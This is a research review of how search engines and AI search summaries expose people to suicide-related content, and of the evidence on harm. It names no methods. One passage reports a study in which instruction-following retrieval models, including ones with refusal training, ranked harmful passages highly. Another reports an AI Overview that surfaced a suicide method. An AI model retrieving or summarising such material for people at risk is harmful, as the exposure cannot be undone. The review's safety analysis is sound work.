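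Suppose, for example, one smoke alarm sounds for 84% of fires and 50% of harmless puffs of steam, and another sounds for 50% of fires and 16% of puffs. In the standard model, d′ is the distance between the two rates after converting each to a position on a normal curve. It is about 1 for both alarms, so they are equally good at telling fire from steam. But β is about 0.6 for the first alarm and 1.6 for the second, because the second sounds only on stronger evidence.

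Phillips and colleagues use d′ to describe how little the harmful and harmless content overlap, and β to describe how readily Google returns harmful results (a higher β means less readily). A query about suicide methods had the largest d′, which they interpret as the most harmful search. It also had the highest β, meaning Google returned harmful results less readily for it than for the other queries.

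Including the plain word for the topic in the search brought up more helpful sites and reduced d′. Adding a word for either of two common addictions had the opposite effect and brought up more harmful content. Phillips and colleagues conclude that it is beneficial for websites to use the topic word, which can identify a site as a health service, but they object to sites that use it to draw vulnerable people to harmful material.

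These results fit the idea that ranking by relevance moves harmful pages up the list, while something else partly offsets the effect. Prevention sites rank well for the word "suicide" because they use it themselves, but less well for questions about methods, which their pages mostly avoid. A page that directly addressed people searching for methods, without describing any, might rank better.

However, signal detection theory was developed for observers who make decisions, and a search engine's β has to be inferred from the list it returns. A high β could mean that Google demotes harmful pages or that few of them matched the query. The study used results from only one engine, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

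### What Google and Microsoft say they do

Google says its approach is to raise the highest-quality information in the results instead of removing low-quality information. It gives quality extra weight on subjects that could seriously affect a person's health, safety or finances. According to Google, this also tends to push harmful content down the list, including coded content that is harder to recognise. The 2023 study's results for coded terms suggest that this effect was weak for them at that time.

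External raters help Google judge whether its ranking systems work. In its guidelines for them, Google (2025) classes pages that are harmful to the reader or to other people as lowest quality. The raters evaluate the systems as a whole and do not set the rank of individual pages.

Google has described its treatment of suicide more specifically in letters to UK coroners. Google (2023) wrote that its algorithms consistently classify forums promoting suicide as low quality, so they do not feature highly in results, "particularly in response to general suicide-related queries". Google (2025) also mentions "specialised ranking approaches for suicide and self-harm queries". Demotion therefore does not depend only on the general quality systems, although Google lists its measures briefly and does not explain how the specialised approaches work.

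Microsoft's policy for Bing is similar. The company treats pages that promote suicide methods as low-authority and assumes that people want authoritative pages unless they clearly indicate otherwise. When harmful pages rank too high, for example because someone is exploiting a data void, Microsoft may adjust the ranking further but does not remove the pages from Bing's index.

Both companies also try to recognise when a person may be in crisis. Google reports that it improved its detection of searches related to suicide and self-harm, and of the intent behind them, between July 2024 and June 2025. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, which covers January to June 2026, describes classifiers that flag queries likely to expose people unexpectedly to self-harm content. When they flag a query, Bing may withhold an AI-written answer, steer the person to another topic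 or send them to the ordinary search results. Microsoft tracks how often the classifiers miss a risky query or block a harmless one, but the report gives no figures.

Bing's *Keeping Trusted Content Visible in an AI-Powered Search World*, published in May 2026, says that when Bing detects a risk, "support should be more visible than harm". Bing tries to do this with helpline notices, which do not by themselves change the order of the links below them.

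These policies limit the role of relevance most when the person's intent is unclear. When the intent is clear, Microsoft says it provides relevant results "even if they are less credible", while trying to make sure they do not mislead people. Google likewise keeps lawful content that its policies do not prohibit available to people who show that they want to explore it. Google acknowledges that this leaves a higher remaining risk for several kinds of harmful content.

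There are good reasons for such a rule, because researchers, journalists, clinicians and bereaved families may legitimately look for disturbing material, and an engine that second-guessed every specific query would fail them. But a detailed question about a method is also a clear expression of intent, and the person asking may be in great danger, so the protection is weakest for some of the people who need it most.

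But a search engine doesn't have to return harmful pages, even when the searcher's intent is clear. In the 2021 audit, asking about a particular method barely worsened Google's results, unlike Bing's and DuckDuckGo's. If ranking explains the difference, Google was already limiting how much relevance affected the results of specific queries, and other engines could have done the same.

### Why position matters as well as prevalence

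An audit that counts harmful pages without regard to their position can miss the effect of demotion. Suppose that two of the ten results on a page are harmful. The prevalence is 20% wherever they appear, but people are more likely to see them at the top. A rank-weighted measure allows for this by giving each position a share of the searcher's attention. One common formula, which search researchers use to score the quality of results, is:

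Weight = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

The first result has a weight of 1.00, the second 0.63, the third 0.50, the ninth 0.30 and the tenth 0.29. The weights of all ten results add up to 4.54. Harmful pages in first and second place receive (1.00 + 0.63) / 4.54, or 36%, of the attention. In ninth and tenth place, they receive (0.30 + 0.29) / 4.54, or 13%. Moving them from the top to the bottom cuts their share by almost two-thirds, while the prevalence stays at 20%. Delisting them would reduce both figures to zero.

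The weights are a convention and do not come from measurements of how people in distress read search results. A steeper formula, with a weight of 1 divided by the rank, would give 51% of the attention to the top and 7% to the bottom. Jussim and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of clicks go to the first five results. The logarithmic weights give those positions 65% of the attention and the steeper ones 78%, so both are plausible for searches in general. Someone determined to find particular information may read much further down the list, and demotion would then protect them less than either formula implies.

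## Do people at risk reach this material, and does it harm them?

Search audits record which pages an engine lists, but only search logs show which ones people open. Search companies rarely publish these logs, though America Online (AOL), then a major US internet provider, released about 21 million queries that some 657,000 subscribers had made between March and May 2006.

### From the results page to the click

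Wong, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Accessing Suicide-Related Information on the Internet*, searched these logs for the word "suicide". They found it in 5,526 queries from 1,625 people (0.25% of the subscribers). After 61% of the queries, the person clicked on a result. The clicks led to 1,344 different pages, and the researchers classified the 1,314 that still loaded in late 2011.

The largest category was entertainment (30% of pages), which included music, films and an adult website with the word in its name. Scientific information made up 18%, support and prevention resources 15%, and pages about particular deaths 11%. Pages with explicit method information also made up 11%, or 15% if a closely related category is included. The researchers judged only two of the 1,314 sites (0.15%) to be pro-suicide. This is apparently the figure that the Italian audit cites as the lowest estimate of pro-suicide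 content.

At most 37 subscribers, or about 1 in 18,000, visited either of the two sites in the three months. They often arrived through searches that did not contain the word "suicide", and Wong and colleagues suspect that many were morbidly curious and did not want to die. More people saw information about methods than encouragement, which matches what the audits found in the search results.

The wording of the query affected clicks as well as results. After searching for the word alone, people most often opened support and prevention resources (130 of 256 queries) and seldom opened pages with method information (24). After the most common query about methods, people mostly opened pages that described methods. Overall, 78% of clicks went to the first page of results, 9% to the second and 13% to later pages, so moving a result to a later page would have hidden it from most of these searchers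 but not all.

The logs do not record which results people saw and ignored, what they did after opening a page, or why they had searched. Some pages may also have changed in the five years before the researchers read them. A bigger problem is that the data are 20 years old, so they predate helpline notices, AI-written summaries and widespread smartphone use, any of which could change what people open.

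In 2013 Wong and colleagues knew of no comparable public dataset, which they attributed to privacy concerns. Later research has mostly asked people what they remember. For example, *Exploring Adults' Engagement with Suicide, Self-Harm, and Eating Disorder Content Online* (Preston-Jones and Bailey Wilson, 2026) drew on interviews that Ofcom commissioned with five professionals and 30 adults who had engaged with such content. Interviews can show how people come across the material, but not how often. Little research outside the search companies has measured what people at risk click on today.

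### Who goes looking

*Exposure to, and searching for, information about suicide and self-harm* (Mars, Heron and colleagues, 2015) used a long-running study of people born in and around Bristol in 1991 and 1992. At age 21, 3,946 of them answered questions about their internet use, leaving out anything they had done for coursework or to help someone else. Of these, 7.5% had used a search engine to look for information about suicide, 3.1% had read a site with information on how to hurt or kill yourself, and 8.2% had read a site offering help.

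Among the 180 young adults who had ever made plans to kill themselves, 29% had read a potentially harmful site, compared with roughly 2% of everyone else. People with plans made up less than 5% of the sample but 42% of those who had reached such sites (3.1% of the sample). Fewer than half of the people who received the questionnaire answered these questions, though a statistical correction for the missing answers produced similar estimates.

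Many people see suicide-related content without searching for it. In the survey *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, 52% of participants had seen content about self-harm or suicide online, but only 10% had looked for it. The content included both supportive and harmful material. Among young people, searching was a stronger sign of risk than exposure. Those with personal experience of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide had about seven times the odds of having searched for the content, but less than three times the odds of having seen it.

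In *Exploring Suicide-Related Internet Use Among Suicidal Mental Health Patients*, Bojanić (2025) surveyed 696 UK adults who had been suicidal in the past year and had used specialist mental health services. Three-quarters (523) had gone online for reasons related to their own suicidal feelings, and 87% of these had searched for content about suicide. Participants volunteered through social media, charities and mailing lists, and more than half had a university degree, so the figures may not hold for patients in general.

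Most participants had more than one motive. Of the 523 who had gone online, 61% had looked for method information and 57% for help or support, but only 11% gave method information as their sole reason and only 4% gave help or support as theirs. Because the same people often look for both, an assistant or search engine that sorted suicidal people into those who want help and those who want to die would misclassify many of them.

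About three-quarters of participants had not looked for a specific site, group or profile. Those who had were more likely to want method information (80%, compared with 59% of the others). By these figures, most people seeking method information still had no particular site in mind, so the search engine's ranking could determine which site they found.

Bojanić also asked participants to rate the effect of their internet use from 0 (very helpful) to 10 (very harmful). The median was 5 overall, and the same for people who had looked for method information and people who had not. But the ratings of those who had looked leaned towards harm, with the middle half running from 4.9 to 6.6, compared with 3.5 to 5.3 for the others. The question covered everything a person had done online, so a bad experience with one page and a good one in a support group could cancel out.

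### What inquests and clinicians record

Studies of people who have died by suicide rely on what others noticed. Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *Online harms?*, examined official investigations, mainly inquests, into the deaths of 544 people aged 10 to 19 in the UK between 2014 and 2016. They found records of a suicide-related online experience, a category that includes online bullying, in 24% of cases. In 13%, the young person had searched for information about methods. The researchers treated an experience as absent if it wasn't recorded, so the real shares are probably higher.

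Figures for adults vary with the definition and the date. Rodway and colleagues cite a review of coroners' records in England from the mid-2000s, which found that the internet had contributed to about 2% of suicides by people over 25. They also cite a later study that found suicide-related internet use in 15% of men who died by suicide between the ages of 40 and 54. The second figure is broader because it counts any evidence of such use, whether or not the internet was judged to have played a part in the death.

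*Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide* (Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues, 2024) draws on clinicians' reports about UK patients who died between 2011 and 2021. Clinicians knew whether the patient had used the internet in a suicide-related way in only 57% of cases. Of those 9,875 patients, 759 (8%) had done so, and 250 of the 759 had visited sites that may have discussed or encouraged suicide. Nearly three-quarters of the 759 were between 25 and 64, although most research on the subject concerns younger people.

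The 8% is almost certainly too low, because clinicians seldom ask patients about suicide-related internet use. Bojanić, Kenworthy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 clinicians in England for a companion study, *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, and none of the clinicians asked about it routinely. Some worried that the question would seem intrusive or give a patient ideas. All of them considered searching for methods risky, and they placed it between having suicidal thoughts and intending to act. They also valued online communities, especially for patients with little support elsewhere. In the 2023 survey, 89% of patients said that no clinician had asked them about this internet use, and only about a quarter had raised it themselves.

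### When a news report names a site

People can also learn of a pro-suicide site from the news. In 2021 a US national news outlet named one in a story about such sites. Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues (2024), in *Internet Search Activity for Intentional Self-Harm Forums After a High-Profile News Publication*, used six months of earlier US Google data to forecast how many searches would have occurred without the story. In the week the story appeared, searches for the named site were 842% above the forecast, and searches for pro-suicide sites as a group were 564% above it.

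The first week's figures are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the named site from 393% to 2,979%. The change over the next six months, excluding the week of publication, is more informative. Searches for the named site stayed about 90% above their earlier average, and searches for the whole group stayed about 80% above theirs. The absolute increase over those months was three times as large for the group as for the named site, so most of the group's increase came from other search terms.

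Many of the extra searches may have come from worried parents, clinicians or curious readers. The data do not show who searched, whether they opened the site, or whether anyone came to harm. The study also did not compare these searches with searches in another country or for a similar site that was not in the news, so another event around the same time could have contributed. But a jump in the exact week of publication is hard to explain without the story. Kelsall and colleagues advise journalists not to name sources of explicit instructions.

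### Why a correlation can mislead

People who search for suicide-related material are at higher risk than people who do not. In the same 2023 patient survey, 32.5% of those who had gone online for suicide-related reasons had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 9.2% of the others. Those who had gone online for these reasons were also about twice as likely to have suicidal thoughts daily or almost daily (Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues, 2025, *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*).

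After adjustment for the frequency and intensity of suicidal thoughts and two other factors, people who had attempted suicide still had 2.81 times the odds of having gone online. The survey did not establish which came first. Someone might search before an attempt, or afterwards to make sense of it. Severe distress could also lead to both the attempt and the search.

An invented example shows how distress alone could create a large gap in suicide attempts between people who search for suicide-related material and people who don't. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 are in severe distress. Half of them search for this material, and 20% attempt suicide whether or not they search. Of the other 900, 5% search and 1% attempt suicide, again whether or not they search. About 11% of searchers would then attempt suicide, compared with about 2% of non-searchers, even though searching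 had no effect on anyone.

Interviews suggest that distress does lead people to search. *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* (Biddle, Derges and colleagues, 2018) is based on interviews with 13 young people from the Bristol cohort and 20 patients treated in hospital after self-harm. The young people mostly had milder suicidal feelings and browsed without a clear purpose, often opening the first results and following links. Three-quarters of the patients had come to search specifically for information about methods, and several said their searches became more focused as their intention to die grew.

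The same interviews also contain evidence that the material influenced people's behaviour. Some of the young people had started by looking for help and ended up reading material that encouraged self-harm or described methods. Many of the patients said that what they had read shaped a later attempt, though some had also read things that deterred them. These accounts are first-hand, but they come from a small number of volunteers recalling past events, all of whom had survived.

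### What cohort and population studies add

A cohort study follows the same people over time, so it can show which events came first. Sueki, Yonemoto and colleagues followed 5,495 Japanese internet users aged 20 to 49 for *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use* (2014). About half had looked online for information about suicide methods, told an anonymous person online that they wanted to die, or consulted an anonymous person online about their mental health. The researchers measured suicidal thoughts twice, six weeks apart, on a scale from 0 to 26.

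People who had looked for method information in the month before the study scored 0.45 points higher at the second measurement than those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.63). This comparison adjusts for starting scores, other measures of mental health, personal circumstances and ways of coping with stress. Disclosing a wish to die within the past month was associated with a difference of 0.55 points, while consulting an anonymous person about mental health was not associated with an increase.

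The average suicidal ideation score of everyone who had used the internet in any of these ways fell from 8.5 to 8.0, while the comparison group's stayed at 2.4. High scores tend to fall at a second measurement because people often enter a study at a bad moment. The internet users' scores fell by less than the model predicted from their starting scores, so the increase that Sueki and colleagues describe is relative to that prediction.

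The adjustment may also be incomplete. Two people might both score 6 at the start, though only one has recently looked for method information. That person's group averages 8.5, so 6 is probably lower than usual for them, while the other person's group averages 2.4, so 6 is probably higher than usual. If both drift back towards their usual level, the person who looked for the information will end up with the higher score even if it had no effect. The groups started 6.1 points apart, so if the adjustment missed a tenth of that gap, the remaining 0.6 points would be more than the estimated effect of looking for method information.

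The study also did not record which sites people visited or what those sites contained. Most of the exposure came before the first measurement of suicidal thoughts, so the starting score would already include any immediate effect. Still, the result held when the researchers adjusted for different sets of factors, and it is better evidence than a survey that asks about everything at once.

Population studies compare the number of suicide-related searches with the suicide rate. *Google Searches and Suicide Rates in Spain, 2004-2013* cites a review of nine such studies, most of which supported a link. A link could make searches useful for forecasting suicide rates, but it is limited evidence about whether the material people find harms them. The people searching may not be the people who die, and a recession or a widely reported death could raise both numbers. Search totals also combine searches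 for methods with searches for help or news.

Bojanić and colleagues studied UK patients who had died by suicide, matching each patient known to have used the internet for suicide-related reasons with five not known to have done so. The comparison can show how the two groups differed, including in the method used. Because every patient had died, it cannot show whether internet use made death more likely. That would require a group of similar patients who used the internet in the same way and survived.

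### The same search can lead to help

Most people in the Bristol cohort who had read a potentially harmful site had also read one offering help (100 of 123, or 81%). Among those in the cohort who had made suicidal plans, 43% had read a help site and 29% had read a potentially harmful one. Mars and colleagues did not ask which kind of site people had read first or whether either kind had affected them.

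How people respond to online support depends on their state of mind. About three-quarters of the young people Biddle and colleagues interviewed had looked for help online, while the hospital patients rarely did and often avoided it when their suicidal feelings were strongest. One young person opened a page that looked pro-suicide but was a sincere plea not to go ahead, and stopped searching for the night. A patient who came across similar pages found them an unwanted interruption. A University of Bristol summary of the wider research reports considerable dissatisfaction with formal online help, so the quality of the help may matter as well as its position in the results.

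### Where the case for harm is strongest

The evidence is strongest for people who already intend to act and are looking for method information. Patients have described using this information to plan an attempt, and it could plausibly cause harm without making anyone more suicidal. When they published their first audit, Biddle and colleagues pointed out that media portrayals can influence the choice of method, which can affect whether a person survives. The Japanese cohort study would have missed this harm because it measured suicidal thoughts, not attempts or deaths.

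The study's small average effect could also come from a large effect in a minority of participants. A difference of 0.45 points could mean a slight change in everyone, or a rise of 9 points in one person in 20 and no change in the rest. The study does not report how the effect varied between people.

The evidence is weaker and more mixed for people with milder or changeable suicidal feelings. They are more likely to come across harmful material by accident, and some view more of it than they meant to, but they are also more willing to accept help. These studies provide little evidence that seeing a pro-suicide page causes suicidal thoughts in people who had none.

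A trial that showed pro-suicide pages to people at random would be unethical, so firmer evidence would have to come from studying what happens when services reduce exposure. The potential harm is irreversible, and the people most likely to reach the material are already at risk. These are good reasons to limit exposure even though nobody can yet say how many deaths that would prevent.

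## How do search assistants choose and summarise web pages?

The people in those studies mostly chose which results to open. A search assistant makes much of that choice for them, and it often uses pages they would never have scrolled down to. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries in September 2025 on Google and on five AI search systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. On average, 53% of the websites an AI Overview drew on were missing from Google's first ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the first 100. Audits of results pages can't show whether these sources are safer or more dangerous than the ordinary results.

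### Why an assistant finds different pages

AI assistants often rewrite one question as several searches, and each extra search is another chance to retrieve a harmful page. If each search had a 5% chance of returning a harmful page, five independent searches would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of returning at least one. Related searches return many of the same pages, so the real increase would be smaller. The chance could even fall if the assistant rewrote the question as searches for help, because queries that asked for help returned almost no harmful pages in the audits.

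Many systems then match the question to passages instead of whole pages. A retrieval model converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system takes the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It can therefore select a paragraph from deep in a long page and may leave out the warning or helpline number at the top. In some systems, a second model then re-ranks the best matches by processing each one together with the question.

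The system also has to merge the results of its different searches. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, adds up a score for each page across all the searches:

Score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank)

A page that comes first in one search and appears in no other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A page that comes 15th in three searches scores 3/75, or 0.040, so it ranks higher despite being outside the top ten in all three. Google doesn't publish how it merges the results of its searches, but a method like this would help explain why so many of its sources come from outside the top ten. It would favour pages that touch on many related questions, such as long guides and busy discussion threads.

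Contracts and permissions also affect which pages assistants choose. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026), in the trade magazine Press Gazette, reported that publishers who sign new deals with Google can't opt out of AI indexing. *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Google began placing boxes of news links inside AI Overviews at the end of July 2026, in up to a fifth of news searches.

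Other sites block AI systems. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 on Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, Google's AI model. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that the other two used regularly, and all 21 blocked the crawler that Google uses for Gemini. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, warn that reliable information is becoming harder to find as more sites block AI. In searches about suicide, blocking could exclude harmful content as well as reliable information. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which can carry harmful posts, blocked the same crawler, and Gemini never cited them either.

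### How far the sources overlap with ordinary results

Grossman and colleagues measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. It runs from 0 (no pages in common) to 1 (the same pages). The overlap between AI Overviews and Google's first page of ordinary results averaged 0.18. Each list had about nine pages, so a score of 0.18 means they shared fewer than three. Gemini scored 0.16 against the ordinary results and 0.11 against AI Overviews, although Google makes all three.

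Chance variation explains little of this. When the researchers ran 100 of the queries twice under the same conditions, the similarity score between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary results and 0.66 for AI Overview sources.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that about 30% of the websites AI Overviews cited were absent from the first page of results. Kirsten and colleagues reported 53%, but they counted only the ten main results. Xu and colleagues collected every link on the first page, about 32 per query, so their list was more likely to include a cited site.

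In the most recent of these audits, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results.

Low overlap does not by itself mean the sources are worse. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's ordinary results had less in common with Bing's than with either AI system's sources. Switching from Google to Bing may therefore change what a person finds more than switching from Google's links to its summary does. In 2021, there was a threefold difference in harmful results between the two engines.

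The AI systems also differed in how often they searched. Kirsten and colleagues asked each one for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could choose whether to search never did, while a version built for search looked up 98% of the answers. Both got every answer right. The search rate for the same questions can therefore depend heavily on how the company has set up the product. Newer models have since replaced these systems, so the exact rates are out of date.

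The sources also change over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the two sets of AI Overview sources overlapped less (Jaccard similarity 0.18) than the two sets of ordinary results (0.45). Grossman and colleagues found that small edits to a query, such as adding a question mark or writing out a contraction, changed the sources of AI Overviews more than they changed ordinary results. Two people who ask about suicide in almost the same words could therefore get summaries based on different pages.

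### Whether the chosen pages are better or worse

Xu and colleagues scored websites for news credibility from 0 to 1. Sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for sites on the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues found the opposite for health questions. The Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often and hospitals and government health services less often, and the pages they cited scored lower on four of six quality criteria, including disclosure of funding and an identifiable expert or institution.

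Half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sport. Xu and colleagues rated whole websites, whereas Agnoli and colleagues rated individual pages. The health questions are closer to what someone in distress might ask. But the differences in page quality were small, and a shift from public health services to commercial health publishers is not a shift towards sites that encourage suicide.

User-written pages are more of a concern, since they made up most of the harmful results in the 2021 audit. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram supplied about 13% of the citations that Xu and colleagues collected. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 11,000 real queries in which AI Overviews cited social media but used comparatively little of its content in their summaries. A person might then see a link to a discussion but little of what it contains.

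A citation is also weak evidence that a sentence came from the cited page. After correcting for errors in their software, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements attached to them. Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements. Xu and colleagues asked simpler questions and found that cited pages did not support 11% of claims.

Overviews without sources matched physicians' criteria about as well as those with sources. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may rely mainly on its training, or may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. If either is true, removing a harmful page from the search index would not reliably remove its content from the answers. Overviews without sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), though the difference was smaller among short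 questions.

### What retrieval models do with harmful queries

A retrieval model can match text by meaning without avoiding harmful text. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) tested six retrieval models with 520 harmful requests of many kinds. The researchers had an AI model write one harmful passage to answer each request and mixed these passages with ordinary ones from Wikipedia. They checked whether each retrieval model ranked the matching harmful passage first.

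The success rate ranged from 16% for an older model to 61% for the best one. The models ranked the matching passage among the first five in 34% to 82% of cases. Five of the six models ranked a harmful passage first for more than 90% of requests, whether or not that passage answered the request.

Two of the retrieval models were adapted from language models that companies had trained to refuse harmful requests. They still ranked the matching passage first in 49% and 61% of cases, so the safety training carried over poorly to retrieval. Models that were better at finding answers to harmless questions also tended to be better at finding harmful passages. In another test, with ten passages for each of 50 requests, the passage that a detailed query described usually ranked near the top. An assistant that makes a person's question more specific could therefore also retrieve harmful material more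 precisely.

The experiment probably overstates what happens on the open web. The researchers created a passage for every request, and retrieval models may rank AI-written text higher. The passages competed only with encyclopedia text, not with prevention pages written to rank for the same words. The models also ran without the quality signals and policies that Google and Microsoft apply. The results do indicate that protection has to come from those signals and policies, or from the model that writes the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) found in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that models writing answers are more likely to give harmful information when a retrieved page contains it, even if the page comes from Wikipedia.

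### No audit of links to pro-suicide sites

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how often AI assistants cite or link to pro-suicide sites. The four studies of AI search described above don't report separate figures for suicide, and some of their samples leave out questions about it. Kirsten and colleagues, for instance, took many of their queries from a collection of chatbot conversations whose creators had removed sensitive material.

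The closest evidence is from Grossman and colleagues, who sorted cited websites into categories. Neither AI Overviews nor Gemini was significantly more likely than ordinary Google results to cite sites with security threats, but Gemini was significantly more likely to cite sites that US schools and libraries block under a federal child-protection law. That law is aimed mainly at sexual images, so the finding is only weak evidence about suicide content. It does show that an AI system that searches through Google can still select pages that a filter for children would exclude.

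An audit of assistants would need more questions than the search audits used. If an assistant linked to a harmful page in 1% of its answers, researchers would have to ask about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing such a link. With the ten or twenty queries that were enough to compare search engines, they would usually see none. Researchers would also have to record the links separately from the text and repeat the questions over time, because the sources change.

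### The AI Overview of a death in July 2026

In the clearest documented case of an AI summary exposing people to information about a suicide method, an executive at a UK newspaper publisher searched Google on June 30, 2026, to check whether a report of someone's death was true. The AI Overview at the top of the page confirmed the death and gave details of how the person had died by suicide. Tobitt ran the same search on July 2 and got a similar summary (*Google AI Overviews give ‘incredibly worrying’ prominence to suicide method*, 2026). The details were in the first two paragraphs, above any link to a news report, and expanding the summary showed more.

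The details came from newspapers, which had rarely given them as much prominence. One cited newspaper had the information in the third paragraph of its story, although another had it directly below the headline. A third did not include it when Tobitt checked, but may have removed it after publication. A summary can keep a deleted detail until Google's crawler revisits the corrected page, or take it from another newspaper that has not changed its story.

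Guidelines from the charities Samaritans and Mind advise journalists not to report suicide methods. An editor who follows them can leave the method out or remove it later, but a system that combines several reports can still include it from another report. Lois Sparkes, Mind's head of safeguarding, criticised both the press coverage and the summaries. She told Tobitt that some summaries did little to direct people to support, and that they gave "an illusion of definitiveness".

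Google's policy of keeping AI Overviews off sensitive topics should have made such a summary unlikely, especially since, according to Xu and colleagues, the policy also covers "rapidly evolving" topics. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews for only about 5% of queries that had begun trending in the previous five days. The policy therefore seems to work for most breaking news, but it failed here, perhaps because the search contained only a name and did not mention suicide.

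Press Gazette asked Google for comment, but its article includes no reply. In a separate dispute, over health summaries that The Guardian had criticised, Google rejected both the examples and the conclusions, according to Search Engine Journal. Mind was also among the critics in that dispute. The Patient Information Forum, a UK group that promotes good health information, reports that Mind's chief executive, Sarah Hughes, launched an inquiry into AI and mental health and said vulnerable people were receiving "dangerously incorrect guidance".

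This is one case, and nobody has measured how common such summaries are. The summary gave method information in a neutral tone and did not encourage suicide. The case is important because someone could have seen this information just by looking up a person in the news, whereas most people in the earlier studies who found method information had typed a query about suicide.

### When a summary exposes more people than a list

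People who read a summary see any harmful content in it, whereas people who get a list of results see the harmful content on a page only if they open it. Summaries can therefore include harmful material much less often than results pages link to it and still expose as many people.

The effect depends partly on how much a summary reduces clicks. In a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, displaying an AI Overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%, according to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication. The experiment covered searches in general. If the same reduction applied to searches about suicide, an AI Overview would cut clicks on ordinary results for those searches by about 40%.

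In this invented example, 1,000 people each see a results page. The page includes a harmful link for 200 of them, and 5% of those 200 open it, so 10 people are exposed. Adding an AI Overview above the list cuts clicks by 40%, so only 6 people open the link. The summary therefore reduces total exposure only if it shows harmful content to fewer than 4 of the 1,000 people, or 0.4%.

If the searchers were looking for methods and 60% of the 200 opened the harmful link, the list alone would expose 120 people. The Overview would cut this to 72, so it could itself show harmful content to up to 48 people (4.8%) without raising the total above 120. But people determined to find methods may still open links if the summary leaves them out. If their clicks fell by only 10%, that limit would fall to 12 people (1.2%).

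On these assumptions, a summary that usually leaves out harmful material helps most when the person is searching for it. When a summary occasionally includes such material, it does the most damage among people who weren't looking for it, as in the July case. Position within the summary also matters. PPC Land cites research from 2025 in which the typical reader scrolled through only about 30% of an AI Overview, and the details in the July case were at the top.

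The example counts every exposure equally, which makes the list look better than it should. A summary might contain one detail from a news report, while a forum page could contain instructions, encouragement and other users to talk to. It would be a real improvement if summaries left out both the encouragement and the link to it. Removing the text alone would achieve much of this, because few people follow links from summaries. *User First Intelligence* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. But even a rare click could matter if it led someone at risk to a community they went back to.

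Summaries also remove variety. Kirsten and colleagues looked at questions with a yes, no or mixed answer and found that all ten ordinary search results agreed for only 16% of them. An AI system combines these differing views into one answer, and asking again five minutes later changed that answer in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the system. A person who gets a single answer about suicide sees no other results that might offer help, so it matters much more whether that answer includes support.

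Agnoli and colleagues' results suggest that AI Overviews usually do well when a question clearly describes an emergency. For 413 such health questions, the Overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time. They did worse on details. Physicians had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful statements to avoid for 2,065 questions, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained at least one. Most of the accuracy points the Overviews lost, however, were for missing content rather than errors. Such omissions could remove a harmful detail from a summary of a page about suicide, but they could also remove the warning or crisis number beside it.

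### Fewer visits to charities

People who get their answer from a summary also have less reason to open a charity's website. *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (McPhee, 2026) reports that several UK charities, including Mind and the Mental Health Foundation, said in August 2026 that their web traffic had fallen significantly over the previous 12 months. Mind and the Mental Health Foundation gave no figures, but the Brain Tumour Charity reported a drop of about 27%.

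Blood Cancer UK, which supplied the most detail, reported that views of its leukaemia page fell by 53% and views of five other pages on specific conditions fell by between 17% and 45%. Views of its general information page stayed fairly stable, while views of its online community rose by 86%. This pattern is consistent with summaries replacing visits for narrow factual questions but not for contact with other people.

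These figures are the charities' own before-and-after comparisons, so they can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. Save the Children told McPhee that it did not think anyone could isolate AI as the single cause. The randomised experiment is better evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks, although it did not cover charities. Health sites seem particularly likely to lose clicks. *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) reports an estimate by the search-data company Sistrix that summaries displaced links to the health sections of major news brands 72% of the time in early 2026.

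No charity has published figures for its pages on suicide. If Google succeeds in keeping AI Overviews off searches that suggest self-harm, crisis pages may have lost fewer visits than pages on conditions such as depression. But many people at risk also look up those conditions, and a charity's page about depression can lead them to a helpline or an online community they had not searched for.

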